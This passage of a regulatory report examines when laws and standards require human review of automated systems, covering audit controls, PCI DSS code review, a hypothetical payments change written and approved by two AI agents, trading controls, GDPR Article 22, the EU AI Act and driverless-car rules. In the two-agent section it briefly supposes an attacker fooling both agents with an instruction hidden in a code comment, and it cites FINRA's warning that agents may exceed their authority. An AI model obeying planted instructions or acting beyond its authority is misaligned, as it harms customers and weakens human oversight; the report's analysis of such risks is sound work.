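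An auditor can test a program that calculates a lender's interest income, but the result shows only how the program worked that day. The test would be worth little if a programmer could change the program the next morning without anyone noticing. The auditor therefore also examines the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations. This usually involves picking a sample of past changes and looking for a record that someone tested each one and that someone other than its author approved it. The auditor also checks whether programmers can put their own code into use.

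This separation is an example of segregation of duties, a control that stops one party from both making and approving the same change or transaction. AS 2201 mentions it only in a note about small companies, which may have too few staff to separate duties and may use other effective controls instead. The standard's definition of internal control also includes reasonable assurance that the company receives and spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. Human approval of software changes is a common way to meet these aims, but the PCAOB doesn't prescribe it.

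The standard's test of whether a control works assumes that a person performs it. The auditor has to determine whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". If that person lacks either, the control is deficient even if its design is sound.

For conventional software, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided the general controls work. It reasons that entirely automated controls don't usually break down through human failure, so it lets an auditor test such a control once and rely on the result in later years after verifying that the control hasn't changed. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking. The auditor must keep testing the general controls and eventually repeat the original test. The data a program uses also matter. An interest calculation may depend on a table of rates,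 and a control designed for positive amounts may fail when someone enters a negative one. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on December 15, 2026 leave these provisions unchanged.

An AI reviewer fits neither category well. It is automated, but it lacks the features that make benchmarking reasonable. Benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program in a stable application, with a reliable record of when each version went into use. As in avionics, a hosted language model may change without notice. Even a frozen model has to make a new judgment about each software change, whereas an interest calculation that is right for one loan should be right for similar loans.

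An auditor would probably have to test an AI reviewer much as auditors test people, by repeating the reviews behind a fresh sample of its approvals each year. Repeating a control is the strongest form of evidence the PCAOB lists. Asking staff whether the control works is the weakest, and is never enough by itself.

### When a card company's code review has to be human

Companies that handle card payments have a more explicit rule about code. The PCI Security Standards Council, which card networks founded, publishes the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Merchants and payment companies have to follow it under their contracts, though it isn't a law. Under Requirement 6.2.3 of the current version, 4.0.1, companies must review their bespoke and custom software for security flaws before release. The review may be manual, automated or both.

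Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual code reviews, so it doesn't require a human reviewer or management approval when the review is automated. In a manual review, the reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and must know about code review and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change before release. Someone counts as management if the company has formally made them accountable for releases and they are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people.

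A company that adds a human reviewer thus takes on duties that a company relying on a scanner avoids. The council's concerns about human reviewers help explain this difference. The council describes code review as tiring and most effective in small amounts, and recommends monitoring reviewers' workloads. It wants management approval so that people can't easily skip the review.

The clause allows automated reviews by any process that checks code against secure coding guidelines and looks for existing and emerging vulnerabilities. A language model that does both could qualify, though the council presumably had in mind scanners that search for known kinds of flaw.

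Two other requirements make it harder to remove people altogether. Under 6.5.1, each change to a system in use needs documented approval by "authorized parties", who the council's guidance says should be individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. Under 6.5.4, the company must separate roles between development and live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes reach customers. The council says this helps catch errors and makes fraud harder, because two people would have to collude to hide it.

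The council's guidance on scripts that run on a payment page expressly accepts either manual or automated authorisation. The council doesn't make the same allowance for other changes, which weakens any argument that an "authorized party" could be an AI agent.

### Two agents and a payments change

A listed company that sells subscriptions and takes card payments might have an AI agent rewrite the code that charges customers. If the bank doesn't respond within ten seconds, the new code sends the charge again and writes the failed request to a log. A second agent, running on the same model, reviews and accepts the change. A deployment pipeline, a program that tests and installs new code, then puts the change into use without any person having seen it.

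The change can charge a customer twice, and make the company count the revenue twice, when the bank has taken the money but its reply is lost. It also stores full card numbers in the log, where an intruder could steal them.

| Step | Under PCI DSS | In a Sarbanes-Oxley audit |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent writes the change | Allowed, since no clause requires a human author | Allowed |
| The second agent reviews it | Could count as an automated review, but not as a manual one, because that needs individuals | Could count as a control if the company can show that it works |
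| Nobody else approves it | Probably breaks 6.5.1 on approval by authorised parties | Probably a missing control, unless management authorised this type of change in advance |
| The pipeline installs it | Breaks 6.5.4 if it accepts unapproved changes or if the agents can bypass it | A weakness for the same reasons |

Suppose the company takes 2 million payments a month, averaging $40 each, and the reply is lost for one in every 1,000 successful payments. The company would charge 2,000 customers twice and overstate its monthly revenue by $80,000, or 0.1%. An auditor might well consider that error immaterial, but under AS 2201 the severity of a weakness depends on the error that could get through, whether or not one has occurred. Another change could get through the same way and misstate revenue by 10%.

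A control elsewhere might compensate. If the finance department compares the company's records with the bank's every month, it should notice the double charges. The auditor can take this into account if the comparison is precise enough to catch a material error. The comparison wouldn't help with the card numbers in the log.

None of these texts settles whether two agents running on the same model count as separate parties. They can count as separate for access, because the company can give them different accounts, so that the first can't approve code and the second can't write it. The council accepts something similar for small teams. One developer may hold two accounts, one with wide powers for development and one with limited access to the live system, as long as extra procedures provide accountability.

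The agents' judgement is much harder to separate. A second person helps because they may know something the first doesn't, and because a dishonest programmer would have to persuade them to risk their job. Two copies of a model share the same training, as in the avionics example, and neither has a job to lose. If the first writes code that treats no reply from the bank as a failed payment, the second may make the same mistake when it reviews the code. An attacker might also deceive both agents with a single instruction hidden in a comment that both read.

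Under a comparable rule in AS 2201, auditors who want to rely on other people's tests should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent. An auditor could reasonably apply the same thinking to the second agent and ask the company for evidence that the agent rejects bad code from a copy of itself.

The company's easiest remedy is to have an accountable person approve each release. That would probably satisfy both the card standard and the auditor, but it might not prevent the double charges, because the approver may know less about lost replies than either agent does. A test that deliberately drops the bank's reply would expose the double charges, and a scan of the log would find any card numbers stored there.

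### Orders too fast for anyone to approve

A person can't approve each trading order, because one firm's programs may send thousands a second. Regulators instead require automated limits on the orders and give people other tasks.

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, a binding rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that it covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. These brokers and dealers must have controls and supervisory procedures that systematically limit their financial exposure. The EU's counterpart, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, is also binding and covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

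| Safeguard | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated limits | Block orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes | Block or cancel orders outside set limits on price, value and volume |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | The trader in charge and independent risk staff monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds |
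| Kill function | Not named in the rule | The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately |
| Senior responsibility | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | Senior management approves a yearly validation report |

The people who monitor trading are "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms, because orders go out unless someone intervenes. The EU's RTS 6 also requires a person designated by senior management to authorise a new trading algorithm before a firm uses it, and any substantial update before the firm makes it. It does not require a person to approve the orders the algorithm sends.

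The US rule has no such clause, but the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, regulates the people responsible for the software. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists among its resources a 2016 notice that requires certain staff who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies to register. An AI agent can't register, so if it wrote a strategy, the duty would presumably fall on whoever directed its work. FINRA also describes periodic testing of a firm's controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. The chief executive needs evidence that a person or software has tested the controls, but doesn't have to test them personally.

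FINRA warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, exceed their authority, or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, but didn't create a new requirement to do so.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force on August 1, 2012, when a faulty software installation cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

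Knight's order router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the original order. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, but did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight added new code that reused an order marker, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code.

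When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The old function couldn't detect that it had filled them, so it kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The SEC's 2013 order describes failures of both people and machines. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required one to. Before the market opened, a system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it.

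Staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too. A kill function might have helped more than letting staff improvise a fix.

People often cite the case to argue that a second person should check installations. That person might have noticed the missing server, but a program that compared the versions on all eight servers would have been more reliable. An enforced limit would also have contained the loss whatever the cause, even one no reviewer had thought of.

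Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate. The SEC found it inadequate because it described the firm's processes for maintaining controls but did not certify that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, far less than it had lost.

### Who may challenge a bank's model

Banks use models to make estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. From 2011, the main US guidance on these models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people look for a model's weaknesses and can get them corrected.

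The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and describes it more clearly as human work. It replaces the old letter's "parties" with "individuals", who need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

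An AI system might have the expertise to challenge a model. Its independence would depend on whether it shared data or methods with that model. Giving it standing is harder, because a challenger may have to tell a senior manager to stop using a profitable model. A bank could let software block a model automatically, but a manager who can switch the software off could still get around the block.

The guidance became less demanding overall, even as its description of the challenger became more human. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that it isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. Effective challenge is therefore closer to a recommended practice than a mandate, though the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

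SR 26-2 also covers the main weakness of the two-agent review. It advises banks to consider the risk from all their models together as well as from each one, because models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods could fail together. But this advice doesn't formally apply to the two agents, since a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for these systems.

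Because of the exclusion, the guidance on effective challenge applies when a bank uses a conventional machine-learning model to score loan applications, but not when it has a language model read them and recommend decisions, even though the language model may be harder to test.

### What replaced the guidance for AI agents

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* defends part of this choice. It argues that rigidly applying the old framework to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful use of them, but that removing a framework without replacing it is risky. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge these systems, on general safety and soundness grounds. This seems likely, since PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had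 begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the agencies would consult on the gap by issuing a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. They don't appear to have issued it by early December. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to take firmer action, the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

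Acting alone, the OCC has since announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" (*Super Intelligence*, November 4, 2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses that term for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework isn't limited to machines that surpass people. It is mainly relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

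The OCC (2026) framework bases oversight more on what could happen if a system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC prepared the framework with AI assistance and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

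The OCC's framework covers humans both in and on the loop. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's definition. Knight's staff had the authority to intervene, but they didn't understand the fault well enough to stop it quickly.

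According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may decide how much human involvement a system needs based on its autonomy, its volume of work, the possible consequences and whether the bank can reverse them. If the company in the payments example were a national bank, it could refund a double charge but couldn't recall stolen card numbers. It might therefore let agents change the retry routine under supervision but require a person's approval for any change to what the system logs. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, so the bank wouldn't have to do either. Its auditor could still want evidence that someone with authority had approved both changes.

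## What do general laws on automated decisions add?

Banking guidance on models exists mainly to keep banks sound. Applicants who are refused a loan because of a model's output have to rely on other laws, which apply across industries and protect people affected by automated decisions. The most influential is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

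### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls the article a general ban with listed exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice reads it the same way, so the article protects people even if they have never objected.

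An organisation may leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

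Article 22 therefore doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it is final. Otherwise, the organisation needs one of the exceptions and usually has to provide a person to reconsider the case afterwards.

Reconsideration helps only those who ask for it. If a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications and 2% of the applicants request a review, a person looks at 200 cases. A fault that affected the other 9,800 might never be discovered.

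### A score can be the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while the banks made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU judges reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

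Under the ruling, a refusal based on a credit score isn't necessarily a human decision just because a loan officer issues it. But the Court set no threshold for strong reliance. A bank that departs from the score in one case out of 100 seems at risk of being found to rely on it strongly, while one that departs from it in 30 probably isn't. These rates are also ambiguous, because officers who study each file and agree with an accurate score produce the same rates as officers who never open the file.

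### What makes a review meaningful

In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's results without any real influence on them.

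Dutch judges applied similar tests to Uber in 2023, after four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts. Uber's systems had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

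Uber lost on this point because it had to prove that the review was real and failed to do so. A record showing only that an employee clicked "confirm" would not have met the court's test, though it might satisfy many of the signature rules in drug manufacturing.

### The pending EU amendment

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The dispute is mainly about the contract exception. Turki explains that an equally effective human alternative can currently count against a claim that automation was necessary. Under the proposal, such an alternative would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

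EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition into a conditional permission. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. The study concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary even though a person could have done the work. The study also raises the concern that a separate change could let employers refuse a worker's request for personal data if the worker wants it as evidence in an employment dispute. Without that data, a driver would struggle to challenge a company's account of its review. The institute is close to the unions, but its concern about evidence seems reasonable, since the company holds the records.

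The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has wavered. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. But the explanatory text of the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the Commission's main point that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

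The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on October 21. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament settles its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

### Britain's more permissive rule

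The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. A British lender can now let software refuse loans without showing that automation is necessary or obtaining explicit consent, as long as it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them give their views and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

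The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to require more of reviewers, or to accept a fairly light check, without a new Act.

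Supporters of the British approach can point out that its safeguards after a decision are much the same as the EU's. The main difference is that an EU lender must justify removing the person from the decision, whereas a British applicant must ask for a person to intervene.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 applies to a decision depending on whether a person took part in it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) concerns how companies build AI systems. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants and those that serve as safety components in many regulated products.

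The first paragraph of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the organisation that will use it (the "deployer") to carry out.

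The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, where appropriate and proportionate. A credit-scoring system shows what these abilities might mean in practice.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean at a lender |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that its training data included few self-employed people, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
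| Stay aware of automation bias | Learn which kinds of applicant it has wrongly refused before |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 620 means a 5% or a 15% chance of default |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve someone the system would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt automatic refusals without losing the applications |

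None of these abilities requires a person to approve each output. A lender could let the system decide thousands of cases a day while trained staff watch for problems, and it would satisfy Article 14 if the staff could understand and stop the system. The article requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, but generally not what they call a gate. The lender would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in place.

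The fifth paragraph does create a gate for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Under the Act's explanatory text, one of them can be the system's operator, and an automatic log can be enough to prove that both checks took place.

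However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the Act's clearest requirement for a human check may not apply in many of the cases it seems to cover. Even with a waiver, the police must not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match.

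### Duties of the deployer

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the system may present a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider.

The duty to follow instructions can make optional oversight mandatory. If a provider's instructions require a loan officer to confirm every refusal, the lender has to arrange this even though Article 14 doesn't require it. The provider could later remove the instruction, without a change in the law, if it had evidence that another safeguard was adequate.

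Human review can also take a system out of the high-risk category. Software that compares a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's past marking may fall outside it if the software isn't meant to replace or influence those grades without proper human review. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring company can't use it.

Articles 14 and 26 both refer to "natural persons", which rules out companies and machines, so a deployer couldn't name a second AI system as the overseer.

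### New dates and the overlap with product law

These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the change became law in about nine months and did not alter the Act's core obligations.

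Lawmakers left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened the general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support staff in learning about AI, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A deployer's overseers will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system for one of the listed uses that is on the market before the December 2027 deadline comes under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The regulation extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the systems are modified.

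How the Act applies to a regulated product depends on which of two lists covers it. Medical devices are on the first, so Article 14 will apply directly to AI devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Software like the retinal screening system would have to let clinic staff monitor it and override a result, but Article 14 wouldn't require staff to confirm each result. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second list as part of a separate reform of device law, but the July regulation didn't move them.

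For products on the first list, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where product law gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. The power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer might be excused from the Act's design requirements, but a hospital would still have to assign a competent overseer.

Aviation is on the second list, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, a duty that led to EASA's proposals on trustworthy AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it can adapt Article 14 to cockpits, or to systems that no pilot watches.

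The regulation also moved machinery to the second list. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, because the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. The provisions to carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled press would therefore have to design it so that people can oversee it, but the factory's duty to provide a competent overseer would have to come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law.

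### Named decisions in US states

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a person to make particular decisions. A California law in force since January 2025, SB 1120, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

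If a doctor requests an MRI scan, the insurer's software may check the form and compare the request with clinical guidelines, but it can't refuse the scan as unnecessary. It could presumably approve the scan, since the ban names only decisions that go against the patient, but the sentence after the ban leaves some doubt because it reserves every determination of medical necessity for a professional. Requiring a human check only for refusals makes sense if the main danger is that patients wrongly lose care, but it wouldn't catch harmful or useless treatment that the software approves.

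Nebraska prohibits insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for such a denial, which might let a doctor add little to the software's recommendation. Arizona requires the medical director who reviews a denial to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule is closer to the standard the Dutch court applied to Uber.

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test for decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit and health care. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, meaning that a business uses the output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

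An employer whose recruiter meets all three conditions falls outside these rules. An employer that lets software alone reject applicants must tell applicants beforehand and explain the decision on request. It must also let them opt out unless it qualifies for an exception, such as by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

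The Californian test depends on what the reviewer knows, does and has the authority to change, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depends on how much the score influences the result. A recruiter who analysed every file carefully but almost always followed the software would probably pass the Californian test, but in the EU the company that supplied the score might still be treated as having made the decision.

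## How did road-vehicle rules come to allow a car without a driver?

Road-vehicle rules depended on a driver who could act at once, because a crash can't be reversed afterwards the way an automated loan refusal can. To allow cars without a driver, regulators and engineers had to find where the rules depended on one and decide what should perform the driver's tasks instead. They have gone further with this than regulators and engineers in aviation or medicine.

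### One steering fault, graded twice

Carmakers grade the hazards of electronic faults with ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard. They score each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity goes up to S3, for injuries that may be fatal. Exposure goes up to E4, for situations that make up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability is the chance that the driver, or someone else at risk, avoids the harm. A hazard scores C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

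A table converts the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Using the table is equivalent to adding the scores: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose the motor that keeps a car in its lane stops working on a gentle motorway bend at 110 km/h, and the car starts to drift.

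| Who could correct the drift | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | B |
| Nobody | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |

The motor, the fault and the road are the same in both rows. Without the driver, the target for random hardware failures tightens from one in 10 million operating hours to one in 100 million. Removing the driver also creates more work for people at the manufacturer, because level D requires a safety assessment by someone independent of the department that built the system.

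The car's design may also have to change. With a driver present, a failing system can sound a warning and switch itself off. A car without a driver has to keep steering until it has stopped somewhere safe, which may require a second motor and power supply.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A camera system that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky has not malfunctioned, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with such limits. Drivers used to compensate for these limits as well as for malfunctions.

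### The driver as a backup

Some rules explicitly rely on the driver to make up for the machine's limits. UN Regulation 171 (text on EUR-Lex) covers systems that help with steering and speed. It allows systems that may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, because the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this".

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, let the driver stop watching the road. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The first version limited them to 60 km/h, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. The system drives and handles failures itself, but the driver can override it at any time and must be ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car has to stop, though it normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h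 and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the limit set by a 2022 amendment.

In Baum and Laux's terms, this driver is still on the loop, even though they may be watching a film. The car has to handle the first few seconds of any emergency without them, so it already has most of the engineering needed to drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

Traffic law also had to change. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Its parties kept that requirement but added an article, in force since July 2022, that allows an automated system to satisfy it if the system complies with technical rules and national law.

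### The UN regulation without a driver

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for systems that do all the driving. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a UN Regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

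The UN Regulation is not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on July 30. Under the treaty, it will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. This matches the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

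The global technical regulation does not bind a country until that country writes it into its own law. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

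A new regulation would have achieved little if existing ones still required a steering wheel. Expert groups therefore checked the existing UN rules for requirements that assumed a human driver, and by June they had submitted 92 amendment proposals covering 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### America's pedals, wipers and mirrors

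US federal vehicle standards govern equipment, while the states decide who or what may drive. A robotaxi with a steering wheel that nobody uses can therefore meet the federal standards, but a car built without a steering wheel has more trouble meeting them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, first tried interpreting the existing ones to fit self-driving cars. In 2016 it told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" in several of them. But the brake standard required a foot control, which software can't use, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. In 2022 NHTSA amended the crash protection standards, partly so that a front seat without controls could count as a passenger seat. Its researchers have since reviewed 81 standards, as described in the agency's *Notice and Request for Comment*.

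In 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to six standards. Five are in the table below, and the sixth concerns tyres. The table also includes standard 111, which Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* gives as an example of the barriers that would remain.

| Standard | What it expects of a driver | Proposal for vehicles without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
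| 102, gears | Reads a display of the gear positions | Drop the display |
| 103 and 104, windscreens | Looks through the glass | Drop the requirements for defrosters, wipers and washers |
| 108, lamps | Operates the signals | Let the vehicle operate them, and allow a cyan lamp that shows it is driving itself |
| 135, brakes | Presses a pedal and sees a warning light | Drop the pedal and show the warning to every seat |
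| 111, mirrors and reversing camera | Looks behind | Not among the six |

The brake proposal is the most careful of these. It would allow vehicles without a brake pedal, but Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that every vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance. The measurement would start when force reaches the pedal or, if there is no pedal, when the system transmits the electronic command.

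NHTSA's windscreen proposal, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), removes more. NHTSA reasons that both standards are "premised on the assumption that a person needs an unobstructed view". They are, but cameras and laser sensors also need a clear view. The existing standard specifies how much of the glass the wipers must clear, but the proposal sets no such test for sensors. NHTSA relies instead on its power to act on defects, and warns that failing to keep sensors clear could count as a defect.

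Neither proposal requires a test of whether the car detects a child in the road. Vehicle standards never needed one, because watching the road was the licensed driver's job. NHTSA is developing its first standard for driving performance, with trials of junction scenarios on a closed site, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a December 3 report from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. The same report quotes NHTSA's head as hoping to finalize the proposed rules soon.

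Tesla began a commercial service in Austin on September 3 without waiting for them. It used the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If Tesla's reading is right, a manufacturer can set aside an assumption built into the standards on its own, and much of the rewriting of those standards was unnecessary. NHTSA's answer to Google about the foot control suggests otherwise.

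### What does the driver's work now

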